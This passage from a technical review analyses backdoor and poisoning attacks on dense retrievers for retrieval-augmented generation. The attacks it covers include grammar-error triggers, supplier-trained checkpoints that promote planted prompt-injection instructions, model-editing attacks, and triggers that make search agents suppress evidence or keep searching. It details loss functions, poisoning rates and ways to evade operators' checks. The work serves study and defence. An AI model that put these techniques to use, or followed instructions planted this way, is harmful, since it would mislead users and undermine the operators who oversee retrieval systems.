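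The poisoned pairs cover thousands of unrelated subjects and mainly have errors in common, so the retriever can apply the bonus to texts it has never processed. When a user's question contains a mistake, the bonus can lift the attacker's passage into the top five, while the correct passages, which mostly have no errors, gain nothing. The passage with the false support address scored 0.55 and had to beat 0.61, so a bonus of 0.07 would be enough.

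A real encoder will not separate meaning from errors so neatly, but dense retrievers do pick up cues of this sort without any attacker. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found that retrievers favor short passages and literal word matches, and that these biases can outweigh factual evidence in ranking.

### Results on five question sets

Long and colleagues copied the experiments from Karpukhin and colleagues' original DPR paper, including the 21 million Wikipedia passages and the five question sets. They poisoned 20% of the training pairs. To create the attacker's passages, they added errors to 10,000 passages picked at random from the collection, or 0.048% of it. The table gives percentages, except for the number of training questions. Accuracy at 5 is for clean queries.

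| Question set | Training questions | Accuracy at 5, ordinary DPR | Accuracy at 5, poisoned DPR | ASR@5, clean queries | ASR@5, queries with errors | ASR@50, queries with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58,900 | 68.50 | 67.37 | 0.53 | 18.92 | 46.04 |
| WebQuestions | 2,400 | 59.50 | 59.74 | 0.30 | 12.50 | 35.29 |
| CuratedTREC | 1,100 | 69.88 | 68.88 | 0.43 | 8.79 | 31.12 |
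| TriviaQA | 60,400 | 70.51 | 71.09 | 0.79 | 41.89 | 73.49 |
| SQuAD | 70,100 | 33.48 | 34.06 | 1.46 | 52.22 | 74.02 |

About one passage in 2,100 belongs to the attacker, so five passages drawn at random would include one of the attacker's for about 0.24% of queries. On Natural Questions, the rate for queries with errors is about 80 times as high. The poisoned retriever's accuracy on clean queries stays within about one point of the ordinary retriever's on every question set, so an operator who ran only the standard test would find nothing wrong.

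However, on four of the five datasets, clean queries retrieve the attacker's passages more often than they do with an ordinary DPR. On SQuAD, the rate rises from 0.20% to 1.46%. These rates are small, but the increase suggests that the bonus also applies to some queries without errors.

The poisoned retriever's top-5 accuracy is 11 to 20 points lower on queries with errors than on clean ones. For SQuAD questions with errors, it retrieves one of the attacker's passages 52% of the time and the correct passage 23%. Long and colleagues don't report an ordinary DPR's accuracy on the same queries, so the errors themselves may cause some of the drop.

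The attack's success varies sixfold between the question sets and rises with the number of training questions. A fifth of the data is about 14,000 pairs for SQuAD but only about 220 for CuratedTREC, so the number of poisoned pairs may matter as well as their share. The number cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack works more than twice as well on TriviaQA as on Natural Questions, although the two have almost the same number of training questions.

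In the revision, Long and colleagues repeat the attack on Contriever, a retriever pre-trained on unlabelled text. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on poisoned data, ASR@5 for queries with errors was 8.86%. This result is easier to interpret than the one for DPR because they also ran an unpoisoned Contriever on such queries, and its ASR@5 was 1.56%. They describe the two models' performance on clean queries as comparable, but nDCG@10 fell from 0.289 to 0.271, and the share of relevant passages found in the top 100 fell from 81% to 77%, a larger loss than for DPR.

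### Which errors and passages work

To save computing time, Long and colleagues ran further tests on WebQuestions with a collection of only 210,000 passages, 100 of them the attacker's. The proportion of attacker's passages was the same as before, but ASR@5 was 6.59% instead of 12.50%. Results from this smaller setting are more useful for comparison with each other than as estimates for a full collection.

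One test replaced the attacker's Wikipedia passages with film reviews from IMDB, again with added errors. ASR@5 rose from 6.59% to 9.10%, and ASR@25 from 11.76% to 14.47%. The attacker's text therefore does not need to resemble the rest of the collection, which matters if the goal is to spread advertisements or propaganda. The test used only 100 passages of each kind, so the increase could easily be due to the particular reviews sampled.

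Subject matter probably still affects which passages the retriever returns. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty question about where the mathematician John Nash went to college retrieved a passage about another person's school years and an internship at NASA. That would fit the simplified score, which adds the bonus to the match in meaning, so the attacker's passages closest in meaning to the question rank highest.

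ASR@5 varied widely with the kind of error. When the poisoned texts contained only one kind, it was 20.37% for wrong verb forms, 20.18% for words replaced with synonyms, 13.19% for articles and similar small words, 8.96% for singular and plural nouns, and 2.22% for prepositions. Replacing a word with its synonym often leaves the sentence grammatical, so a grammar checker would not reliably catch that version of the trigger.

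In another test, Long and colleagues removed the rarer replacements from their table, and success fell by a large margin. They conclude that the attacker should keep a broad range of errors. However, verb forms alone and synonyms alone both did better than the mixture of all 27 types, even in the full collection. A narrow trigger may be easier for the retriever to learn, while a broad one is more likely to turn up in what people type. Raising the number of errors per sentence helped little.

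The errors also determine whose searches the attack affects. NUCLE's essays come from learners of English, who would set off such a trigger more often than other people. When Long and colleagues used a second collection of errors, which they attribute to native speakers, the attack still worked but was slightly weaker.

### Who could alter a fifth of the training pairs

Long and colleagues call their attack practical because the attacker needs neither the model's weights nor any details of the training, which is an advantage over attacks that compute gradients through the victim's model. But the attacker needs extensive access to the training data. A Wikipedia editor can put errors into passages but not into the matching questions, which come from search logs or annotators. Someone who alters both sides of thousands of pairs is more likely to be the data set's publisher, a contractor who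 writes or cleans it, or a person who distributes a modified copy.

Almost no outsider could poison 20% of the training pairs for the largest retrievers. Zhang and colleagues selected roughly 12 million pairs for the second training stage of Qwen3 Embedding, so an attacker would have to poison 2.4 million of them. Such an attack is unrealistic by the standard that Carlini and Terzis applied to image data. At their own poisoning rate of 0.01%, the attacker would need only 1,200 pairs.

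It is unknown whether a rate anywhere near that low would work on a text retriever. Long and colleagues tried seven rates between 5% and 50%. Success generally rose with the rate, although not between 15% and 30%, and was highest at 50%, where they admit the poisoning would be easy to detect. Nobody seems to have published a replication that tests rates below 5% or one that uses a retriever built from a large language model.

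The image experiments are a poor guide to the missing figures because the two attacks teach different associations. A false caption links the trigger directly to the label the attacker wants, whereas a clean-label pair links grammatical errors only to other errors, and the retriever has to extend this link to passages on unrelated subjects. Carlini and Terzis's trigger also had to make its target label outrank 999 others, while an attacker's passage has to reach the top five among 21 million. For both reasons, the grammar attack probably needs more poison, but how much more is unclear.

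The attacker also has to get passages into the collection and keep them there. The main experiment used 10,000 of them and counted a query as a success if it retrieved any of them. On Natural Questions, a given passage therefore appeared in the top five for fewer than one faulty query in 10,000, on average. A spammer with a single message would have to post thousands of versions of it. On Wikipedia, volunteers who correct the grammar would also remove the trigger without knowing it was there. Automatic filters are a weaker obstacle, because a language model's likelihood scores did not separate these passages well from ordinary ones.

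The attack's reach also depends on how often people make mistakes when they search. Long and colleagues cite figures from the proofreading company Grammarly of 39 mistakes per 100 words in social media posts and 13.5 in emails, and infer that errors in queries are common too. But many queries are strings of keywords without articles or verbs, and it is unclear how a poisoned retriever would handle those. Frequent errors would also make the attack easier to notice. If one query in five had errors, about 4% of all queries would return one of the attacker's passages in the top five, based on the figures for Natural Questions. An operator who read a few hundred real searches and their results would probably find several such cases.

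The attack is most plausible against small data sets. A company that adapts a retriever to its own field may have only a few thousand training pairs, perhaps from a public forum or an outside supplier. Karpukhin and colleagues' results suggest that even 1,000 examples can change a retriever a good deal. In a data set this small, even a high poisoning rate requires few pairs. On WebQuestions, 20% is about 480 pairs, not many more than the 300 images in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor. The lowest rate Long and colleagues tried would be about 120 pairs.

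## How the choice of negative examples shapes a planted trigger

In the grammar attack, the attacker writes some of the training pairs, but the developer who trains the retriever picks the negatives. Long and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on WebQuestions with different sets of negatives. Depending on the set, 3% to 60% of queries with errors retrieved one of the attacker's passages.

### The same poison with different negatives

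Every run used a 20% poisoning rate. In two runs, Long and colleagues kept the poisoned passages out of the negatives but still trained on the poisoned pairs. A developer could not do this deliberately without knowing which pairs were poisoned, but it isolates the effect of using poisoned passages as negatives. The figures are percentages.

| Negatives for each query | ASR@5, queries with errors | ASR@5, clean queries | Accuracy at 5, clean queries |
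|---|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | 3.45 | 0.10 | 51.13 |
| 127 in-batch, without poisoned ones | 8.42 | 1.03 | 46.41 |
| 63 in-batch and 64 hard | 10.33 | 0.25 | 60.93 |
| 63 in-batch and 64 hard, without poisoned ones | 50.10 | 7.19 | 57.97 |
| 128 hard | 59.94 | 14.47 | 60.24 |

WebQuestions has about 2,000 test questions, so a rate of 0.10% is about two questions, and the smallest differences in the rates for clean queries are weak evidence. The large gaps are well beyond sampling error, but they come from one question set, with a single figure reported for each setting.

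Long and colleagues attribute the pattern to the source of the negatives. The hard negatives come from clean text, while the in-batch negatives include the positives of other poisoned pairs. When one of those positives serves as a wrong answer to a query with errors, the loss pushes the two texts apart, which works against the attacker. With hard negatives alone, nothing pushes texts with errors apart, and they cluster in the embedding space. Removing the poisoned passages from the mixed set raised ASR@5 almost to the level of the hard-only run, which supports this explanation.

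The explanation is incomplete, because ASR@5 reached only 8.42% with the 127 in-batch negatives, which also had no planted errors once the poisoned ones were removed. Clean negatives seem to help the attacker much more when some of them are hard.

### A toy model with two bonuses

The simplified score used earlier for the grammar attack gave a passage with errors a bonus $a$ only when the query had errors too. It therefore cannot explain why clean queries retrieve the attacker's passages. The toy model below, which is only an illustration, adds a second bonus $b$ that a passage with errors receives from every query:

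$$s(q,p)=m(q,p)+b\,e(p)+a\,e(q)\,e(p)$$

As before, $m$ is the match in content and $e$ is 1 for texts with errors. A clean query adds $b$ to the score of the attacker's passage, and a query with errors adds $a+b$. The attacker wants $a+b$ to be large and $b$ to be small.

Raising $b$ slightly raises the score of every candidate with errors by the same amount, so the derivative for $b$ is the sum of the score gradients of those candidates. Each negative with errors contributes $P_j/\tau$, and the positive contributes $-(1-P_+)/\tau$ if it has errors. With $W$ again standing for the total softmax weight of all candidates with errors, the sum is

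$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\bigl(e(p_+)-W\bigr)$$

The derivative for $a$ is this expression multiplied by $e(q)$. For a poisoned pair, both derivatives are $-(1-W)/\tau$, so training raises $a$ and $b$ equally, in proportion to the softmax weight on the error-free candidates. For a clean pair, the derivative for $a$ is zero and the derivative for $b$ is $W/\tau$, so training lowers $b$, but only if passages with errors are among the negatives.

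The "bad guy" example shows how strong these pulls are. The scores are again 0.6 for the positive, 0.5 for the filming passage and 0.2 for the Dalai Lama passage, the temperature is again 0.1, and both bonuses start at zero.

| Texts with errors | Pull on $a$ | Pull on $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Query and positive | +2.79 | +2.79 |
| Query, positive and Dalai Lama passage | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Query, positive and filming passage | +0.13 | +0.13 |
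| Dalai Lama passage only | 0 | −0.13 |
| Filming passage only | 0 | −2.65 |

Errors in the filming passage nearly cancel the upward pull, while errors in the Dalai Lama passage hardly change it. The softmax weight of a negative with errors limits how much that negative can counteract the trigger.

### What the model explains

Hard negatives make the trigger useful because they match the question's content too, so a difference in grammar helps the retriever separate the right passage from the wrong ones. If the question had two easy negatives at 0.2 and no filming passage, content alone would separate them, and the pull on both bonuses would be 0.35 instead of 2.79. This would account for the low 8.42% in the run with clean but easy negatives.

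One hard negative per query may be enough. In their mixed setting, Long and colleagues followed DPR and shared one BM25 passage per question across the batch, so most of a query's "hard" negatives had been chosen for other questions. If the hard-only run did the same, nearly all of its negatives were about as easy as in-batch ones. In the example, the filming passage alone accounts for 95% of the upward pull.

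In-batch negatives keep the trigger from affecting clean queries. When all the negatives come from clean text, a passage with planted errors is never used as a negative, so the retriever can learn to treat errors as a sign of a right answer for any query. In the toy model, $a$ and $b$ then grow together. Suppose that each reaches 0.04. The passage with the false support address, which scored 0.55 and had to beat 0.61, rises to 0.63 for a query with errors and enters the top five. For a clean query it reaches only 0.59 and stays out, but it would get in if it had started closer to the cutoff. This is the toy model's explanation for the 14.47% of clean queries that retrieved an attacker's passage in the hard-only run.

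In a batch of 128, by contrast, a poisoned passage is the right answer to one query and a wrong answer to the other 127, about 100 of which are clean. Those clean queries push $b$ down, and they push harder as it grows. If $b$ reached 0.3, a Dalai Lama passage with errors would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and its downward push on $b$ would increase from 0.13 to 2.12. When a fifth of the pairs are poisoned, the pushes on $b$ balance when

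$$0.2\,(1-\overline{W}_{\text{poisoned}})=0.8\,\overline{W}_{\text{clean}}$$

where the bars denote averages over poisoned and clean queries. The weight that clean queries give to passages with errors is then a quarter of the weight that poisoned queries give to passages without them. As the retriever gets better at the poisoned pairs, both weights shrink. Nothing in the training data lowers $a$, so the retriever keeps the trigger but learns to check the query first.

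Removing the poisoned negatives lets poisoned pairs raise the two bonuses more, and clean queries no longer lower $b$. In the mixed setting, this made the attack about five times as successful on queries with errors and 29 times as visible on clean ones.

The toy model predicts the direction of each effect but not its size in percentage points. It holds the content scores fixed, whereas real training also improves them, which weakens the pull on the bonuses. It treats errors as either present or absent, although an encoder recognises some kinds better than others and ordinary Wikipedia text also contains mistakes. The equality of $a$ and $b$ in the hard-only case assumes that the two bonuses are separate parameters learned at the same rate, which BERT does not guarantee. Any one of the attacker's 10,000 passages could make a query count as a success, so a small change in the bonus could have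 a large effect on ASR.

Experiments on image models suggest that the choice of negatives affects what a model learns. *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (2020) found that training needed only the hardest 5% of negatives, and that the easiest 95% were not enough on their own. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) found that harder negatives change which features a model represents, strengthening some at the expense of others. Neither paper tested planted triggers.

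### Better rankings and stronger triggers

Developers use hard negatives because they improve search. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) compares MRR@10 scores on MS MARCO, a large collection of web search queries. MRR@10 is the average, across queries, of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten. In-batch negatives gave 0.261, BM25 hard negatives 0.299, and ANCE, which searches for new hard negatives during training, 0.330.

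*Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) attributes the gain from hard negatives to a difference in objective. Random negatives mainly reduce the total number of wrongly ordered pairs, while hard negatives reduce errors at the top of the ranking. The attacker competes for those same top places. In the WebQuestions runs, replacing half of the in-batch negatives with hard ones raised accuracy on clean queries by almost ten points and tripled the attack's success.

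Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this, because the hard-only retriever's accuracy at 5 is within a point of the best in the table. Long and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which counts a query as correct only if the top k passages include the correct one and none of the attacker's. On clean queries at k = 50, the hard-only retriever scores 77.81% on ordinary accuracy and 48.62% on the stricter measure. A developer can compute the stricter measure only if they know which passages are the attacker's. However, one clean query in seven returned one of those passages in its top five, so anyone who read the results would soon notice. Long and colleagues conclude that hard negatives alone suit an attacker who wants to do the most damage, and a mixture suits one who wants to stay hidden.

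Among current retrievers, Qwen3 Embedding mixes in-batch and hard negatives, while the fine-tuning stage of Giga-Embeddings uses no in-batch negatives and is closer to the hard-only run. Both train at a temperature of about 0.02, while Long and colleagues used 1. At 0.02, the Dalai Lama passage, raised to 0.5 by its errors, would push $b$ down with a strength of 0.33 instead of 2.12. Easy in-batch negatives might therefore restrain the trigger later, or less, than they did in DPR.

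Methods for choosing hard negatives do not normally consider features such as grammar. *CA-HNM* (2026) notes that they define hardness mainly by word overlap, embedding similarity or rank. A negative can be hard by all three criteria and still differ from a poisoned positive in its grammar. In the toy model, this difference creates the danger, since a hard negative that also contains grammatical errors nearly cancels the pull on the trigger. Developers could in principle reduce the danger and keep the ranking benefit of hard negatives by matching their style to that of the positives.

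Negatives written by a language model could weaken a planted trigger or strengthen it. In *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026), GPT-5 receives a query, its positive and an existing negative, and writes a new negative that keeps the surface similarity but changes the meaning. The new passage would work against the trigger if the model copied a poisoned pair's errors, but if the model corrected them, the passage would be another clean hard negative, which is what the attacker needs.

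Searching for new negatives during training, as ANCE does with recent versions of the retriever, could also either weaken or strengthen the trigger. If the collection contains passages with planted errors, a growing bonus should bring them into the negatives, where clean queries would push $b$ down and queries with errors would weaken the pull on $a$. If the collection is clean, the search only finds closer error-free negatives and probably strengthens the trigger. An attacker would do better to add his passages after training, as Long and colleagues do.

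### Filtering and relabelling

Mining hard negatives also brings in false negatives. According to Wischounig and colleagues, RocketQA estimated that 70% of the top-ranked passages not labeled relevant were in fact relevant. They attribute a rise in MRR@10 from 0.330 to 0.370 to dealing with this problem, but the two scores come from ANCE and RocketQA, which also differ in other ways.

*Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025) filters out false negatives with a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and passage together. It drops a hard negative that scores above 60% of the positive's score, and also excludes that passage from the query's in-batch negatives. This could help an attacker if the cross-encoder had learned the trigger from the same poisoned pairs. For example, a negative at 0.2 and a positive at 0.6 have a ratio of 33%. If the trigger added 0.5 to both scores,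 they would become 0.7 and 1.1, a ratio of 64%, and the filter would drop the negative. The developer would then have partly recreated the experiment in which removing poisoned negatives strengthened the attack. A cross-encoder trained on clean data should not have this problem.

In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) relabel false negatives instead. They use GPT-4o mini to find them in the training data and the more accurate GPT-4o to check the results. According to the paper's table, 326,301 of 485,823 MS MARCO training pairs (67%) have at least one false negative, although the text gives 56%. The following scores are average nDCG@10 on 16 BEIR collections.

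| Treatment of false negatives | E5 (base) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 0.508 | 0.504 |
| Removed from the negatives | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| Relabelled as positives | 0.515 | 0.518 |

Relabelling improved both retrievers, while removal made little difference. *ARHN* (2026) applies relabelling with open-source language models.

The toy model suggests that relabelling false negatives as positives could also weaken a planted trigger. Suppose that relabelling gives a poisoned query an error-free passage as an additional positive. For that new pair, $e(q)$ is 1 and $e(p_+)$ is 0, so both derivatives become $W/\tau$ and training lowers both bonuses. The effect requires some passages with errors among the negatives, so clean hard negatives alone would not produce it. Removing the false negative instead of relabelling it would not create such a pair. Thakur and colleagues did not test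 poisoned data, and their procedure would leave the original poisoned pairs in place because it treats existing positives as correct.

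## Retrievers fine-tuned or edited by their supplier

In the grammar experiments, the attacker could write training pairs, but the victim did the training. A supplier, meaning anyone who publishes a retriever's checkpoint (the file of trained weights that others download), controls the training too. The supplier picks the pairs, the negatives, the loss and the temperature, and can test the result as often as necessary before releasing it. The organisation that adopts the checkpoint then uses it to encode both its documents and its users' queries, so the supplier influences both vectors in every comparison.

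The adopter still chooses the document collection and the language model, and may train the retriever further. Adopters will reject a checkpoint that retrieves poorly, so the supplier has to plant a preference without degrading ordinary results.

### One loss for ordinary search and one for the attack

A supplier can pursue both aims by training on a sum of two losses. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, write the sum as

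$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{attack}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the retriever's weights. The clean term is the usual contrastive loss on ordinary pairs. In its simplest form, the attack term is the same loss on the queries that the supplier wants to control, with the target passage as the positive and the genuine answer among the negatives. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the attack counts relative to ordinary search.

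An invented example shows the effect of $\lambda$. The passage with the false support address scored 0.55 and had to beat 0.61 to enter the top five. Let $x$ be the amount by which training raises its score. A well-trained retriever starts near the lowest point of its clean loss, where small changes raise that loss only slightly and larger ones raise it disproportionately more. Suppose, then, that the clean loss rises by $5x^2$ while the attack loss falls by $x$. The sum $5x^2-\lambda x$ is lowest at $x=\lambda/10$. A weight of 0.5 lifts the passage to 0.60, just short of the top five. A weight of 0.7 lifts it to 0.62, which is enough, and adds about 0.025 to the clean loss. Doubling the weight to 1.4 doubles the rise in score and quadruples the increase in clean loss, to about 0.1.

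How steeply the clean loss rises depends on what activates the attack. If the controlled queries contain a trigger that ordinary queries lack, the retriever can respond to the trigger alone. Reducing the attack loss then barely raises the clean loss, so a wide range of weights will work. If the controlled queries resemble ordinary ones, the change also affects similar ordinary queries, and the weight matters more. A supplier can try several weights and measure the effect on both losses, which someone who only poisons data cannot do.

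The ratio of poisoned to clean training examples can have the same effect as an explicit weight on the attack loss. Xu and colleagues trained on 27,500 clean examples and 2,752 poisoned ones. Summing a single loss over such a mixture is equivalent to adding the average attack loss, weighted by about 0.1, to the average clean loss.

### Triggers, topics and single questions

These attacks differ in which queries they bind to a passage. *TrojanRAG* binds queries that contain a trigger. *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Clop and Teglia, 2024) binds all queries on a topic to one document. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) binds individual questions. Liu and colleagues apply their method, CAREAttack, to lists of 100 prompts.

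| Attack | Activated by | Objective | Retriever | Retrieval result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TrojanRAG*, rebuilt by Dai and colleagues | A trigger in the query | Contrastive loss between triggered queries and planted passages | Contriever | Planted passages fill the top five |
| Clop and Teglia | A topic | One contrastive loss over clean and poisoned pairs | GTE-large | Target document first for 97–100% of queries |
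| Dai and colleagues | A chosen question | Contrastive loss plus a penalty for moving query vectors | Contriever | Planted instruction in the top five for every question |
| Liu and colleagues | A list of prompts | Margin loss, weight edit and repair | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Target passages fill nearly all of the top five |

These results cannot be used to rank the attacks, because the passages differ in how hard they are to promote. A false answer to a question is easier to promote than an instruction to the language model, because the answer is already on the question's subject and the instruction is usually unrelated to it.

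In Clop and Teglia's attack, the attacker supplies data and the victim runs the fine-tuning, but a supplier could run the same training before publishing the model. The training freezes the document encoder and changes only the query encoder. All the poisoned pairs share one positive, a document with instructions for the language model. Because that document's vector is fixed, the training has to move every query on the topic close to it. The document's wording hardly matters for retrieval, so the attacker can write it entirely for the language model.

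The researchers tested Alzheimer's disease, a topic with an obvious keyword, and nutrition, which has none. For comparison, they left the retriever unchanged and planted documents that ChatGPT had written to suit the topic. In a medical collection of 3,633 documents, a planted document ranked first for 63% of the Alzheimer's queries but only 14% of the nutrition queries. In a general collection of more than 5 million documents, the figures were 17% and 6%. The fine-tuned retriever ranked a planted document first for at least 97% of queries in all four cases, so it worked almost as well for the topic without a keyword. First place matters because language models in their tests followed planted instructions more often when the document was near the top of the list.

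The poisoning did not make ordinary search worse. On the medical collection, the top result was relevant for 48% of ordinary queries before fine-tuning, 52% after fine-tuning on clean data, and 51% or 52% after fine-tuning on poisoned data, so a developer who compared the poisoned retriever with the original would see an improvement.

Dai and colleagues designed their attack for language models that check retrieved passages. When common system prompts told the model to verify the passages or use its own knowledge, the average success rate of earlier attacks fell from 82.3% to 22.3%. Their attacker therefore plants passages with the false answer, along with an instruction to rely on them, and then edits the retriever to associate this instruction with the question.

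For a chosen question $v$ and a planted instruction $i$, the attack loss is

$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\log\frac{e^{s(v,i)/\tau}}{e^{s(v,i)/\tau}+e^{s(v,i')/\tau}}-\log\frac{e^{s(v,i)/\tau}}{e^{s(v,i)/\tau}+e^{s(v',i)/\tau}}$$

Here $i'$ is a harmless instruction that resembles the planted instruction $i$, and $v'$ is a question similar to $v$. The first part raises the score of $v$ with $i$ above its score with $i'$. The second part raises it above the score of $v'$ with $i$, which stops the attack from spreading to similar questions. In the grammar attack, clean queries that happened to be in the batch prevented this spread, whereas here the attacker chooses the counterexample.

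Instead of using a clean retrieval loss, Dai and colleagues penalise any change in the direction of the two questions' vectors. In their formula, $\lambda$ multiplies this penalty, so a larger value makes the attack more cautious, the opposite of its effect in the formula above. Because the questions' vectors should stay where they are, the edit has to move the instruction's vector towards the question's. Clop and Teglia's training instead moves the queries towards a fixed document. Moving the instruction works only because the adopter will encode it with the edited model.

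A second network, trained on 100 examples, converts the gradient of this objective into a small change to the retriever's weights. Training it took 338 seconds for one question, and each edit then took about 2.5 seconds. On Natural Questions (NQ), with GPT-4o mini as the language model, the system gave only the attacker's answer for 94% of questions. The best attack that planted documents without changing the retriever reached 48%.

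However, the evaluation edited the retriever separately for each question, so the 94% applies to checkpoints that each attack one question. When one checkpoint attacked 25 questions, the instruction still reached the top five for 96% of them, but the success rate fell to 78%. Ordinary search also deteriorated, and the paper's claim of a difference below 1% covers only the easiest case. On HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on more than one document, nDCG over the top 100 results fell from 52.89 points by 0.26 with one targeted question and by 4.64 with 25. For a GTE retriever, even a single-question edit lowered the score on NQ by 2.56 points.

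The paper also compares its attack with *TrojanRAG*, which claims to activate reliably across retrievers and language models with little effect on normal queries. Dai and colleagues rebuilt *TrojanRAG*'s attack on NQ with two kinds of trigger, rare tokens and short conversational phrases. When they trained the retriever to promote the false passages, those passages filled the top five, but the language model, which was told to check them, repeated the false answer for only 41% or 42% of questions. Promoting the instruction instead raised this to 62% or 65%. When they trained the retriever to promote both, it returned the false passages and never the instruction. They attribute this to the false passages already matching the question, which makes promoting them an easier way to lower the training loss. The rebuilt attack also improved ordinary search on NQ but made it much worse on HotpotQA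 and MS MARCO. These measurements come from a competitor and involve a defence that *TrojanRAG* was not designed to overcome, so they are stronger evidence of how hard it is to deliver instructions than of which attack is better in general.

### Edits calculated from a formula

Liu and colleagues replace most of the training with a direct calculation. For a prompt $q$, a target passage $t$ and a competing passage $b$, their loss is

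$$\max\bigl(0,\;m-s(q,t)+s(q,b)\bigr)$$

The method's loss falls to zero once the target's score exceeds the competitor's by the margin $m$, whereas a softmax loss would still have a small gradient. The method combines the gradient of its loss with a second direction, which points from a softmax-weighted average of the competitors' vectors towards an average of the target passages' vectors. With dot-product scores and one target passage, the contrastive loss moves a query's vector in this second direction, so the method works towards the contrastive objective even though its own loss has no softmax.

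The next step converts the desired movement into a change of weights. A layer in the network multiplies its input vector $k$ by a matrix of weights $W$. The attacker wants to add a matrix $\Delta W$ such that the layer's output for the chosen prompt changes by roughly $r$, while keeping $\Delta W$ small. For a single prompt, the least-squares solution, and its effect on any other input $k'$, are

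$$\Delta W=\frac{r\,k^{\top}}{\lVert k\rVert^2+\rho},\qquad \Delta W\,k'=\frac{k^{\top}k'}{\lVert k\rVert^2+\rho}\;r$$

where $\rho$ is a constant that penalises large edits. If $k$ has length 1 and $\rho$ is 0.1, the chosen prompt receives 91% of the intended change. An input whose dot product with $k$ is 0.2 receives 18% of it, and an input at a right angle to $k$ receives none. An edit therefore affects other texts in proportion to how similar they are to the prompt at that point in the network. The same weights also process passages, so it can shift their vectors too.

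Among 100 prompts, two may have similar inputs but need opposite changes, and calculating a single edit for all the prompts would partly cancel both changes. Liu and colleagues put such prompts into separate groups, calculate an edit for each group and remove the parts of the edits that conflict. A repair stage then adjusts the edited weights using a version of the combined objective. One term restores the original rankings for a sample of other queries, another keeps the target passages ahead, and a third limits the size of the repair. The method changes 1.58% of the weights in Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

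Each prompt had five target passages, so the attacker could fill the entire top five. The table compares the full method with two simpler ones on this retriever. PoisonedRAG, shown in the better of its two versions, optimises only the text of the planted passages. MEMIT is an existing editing method that makes one calculation for all prompts. The last two columns give the change in the average number of correct passages in the top five for other queries.

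| Method | Target passages in top 5, NQ | Target passages in top 5, MS MARCO | Change for other queries, NQ | Change for other queries, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified retriever | 2.65 | 1.87 | 0 | 0 |
| PoisonedRAG | 4.57 | 4.29 | 0.0039 | 0.0000 |
| MEMIT | 4.90 | 4.86 | 0.0824 | 0.0383 |
| CAREAttack before repair | 5.00 | 4.87 | 0.0747 | 0.0312 |
| CAREAttack after repair | 4.93 | 4.84 | 0.0024 | 0.0209 |

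The starting values are high because Liu and colleagues measured them with the malicious passages already in the collection. On NQ, those passages filled more than half of the top five places with the unmodified retriever. On HotpotQA they filled an average of 4.72 out of 5, which left almost nothing to gain. PoisonedRAG achieved more than 80% of CAREAttack's gain on both NQ and MS MARCO without changing the retriever. An attacker who can write freely in the collection therefore gets only a modest benefit from editing the model as well. Editing helps more when the attacker wants to promote natural text or passages that other people wrote.

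MEMIT achieved almost the same promotion, so the main benefit of the additional steps is less damage to other queries. But this benefit is inconsistent. On the second retriever, BGE-M3, MEMIT changed the results for other queries by 0.0077 on NQ, compared with 0.0201 for the full method.

The last few places in the top five still affected the generated answers. On MS MARCO, an older language model, Mistral-7B, gave the attacker's answer to 3% of prompts with a clean collection, 47% with the planted passages and 93% with the edited retriever. On NQ, the edit raised the rate from 73% to 98%. After further fine-tuning of the retriever on clean pairs, the target passages still filled 4.80 of the top five places on NQ and 4.29 on MS MARCO. An adopter who adapts the checkpoint to another field would therefore probably not remove the edit by accident.

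### Search agents that query repeatedly

A search agent is a language model that searches, reads the results and decides whether to search again or answer. Using a search agent makes the attack harder, because the supplier cannot know in advance what later queries the agent will write. It also gives the retriever more influence, since each result can affect the next query and the decision to stop.

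Xu and colleagues tested this with an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, which received three Wikipedia passages per search. They changed only the retriever, either E5 or Contriever, and added nothing to the collection. Their triggers were a common noun, a question word and a pair of symbols. Every search in their system includes the user's original question along with the agent's new query, so a trigger in the question is present in every round. If the agent sent only its own query, it might drop the trigger after the first search, and the attack would probably be less reliable.

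The attack losses extend the contrastive loss to all $T$ rounds of a search. In a common notation,

$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\sum_{d\in P_t}e^{s(x_t,d)/\tau}}{\sum_{d\in C_t}e^{s(x_t,d)/\tau}}$$

where $x_t$ is the triggered input in round $t$, $C_t$ is the set of candidate passages and $P_t$ contains the passages that the supplier marks as positive. The choice of $P_t$ determines what the attack does.

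To suppress evidence, the supplier takes one of the passages that the original retriever scored lowest, excluding any that support the answer, and marks it as the positive. The supporting passages then act as negatives whenever the trigger is present. Each question can have a different useless passage, so the retriever learns to return poor matches in general instead of one particular document.

To promote one document, the supplier marks it in every round. A training batch may contain several copies of this document because it is the positive for every poisoned query. The ordinary loss would treat the extra copies as negatives and push the query away from the document. Summing over all the copies in the numerator avoids this.

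Prolonging the search takes an extra step, because no passage is marked in advance as one that keeps an agent searching. Xu and colleagues trained a separate model on records of earlier searches to estimate how strongly a passage is associated with stopping. They treated passages from the last round of a completed search as examples of stopping, and all others as examples of continuing. In the strongest version of the attack, the supplier then marks passages with low stopping scores as positives. The published retriever does not contain the separate model, which only helps to build the training data.

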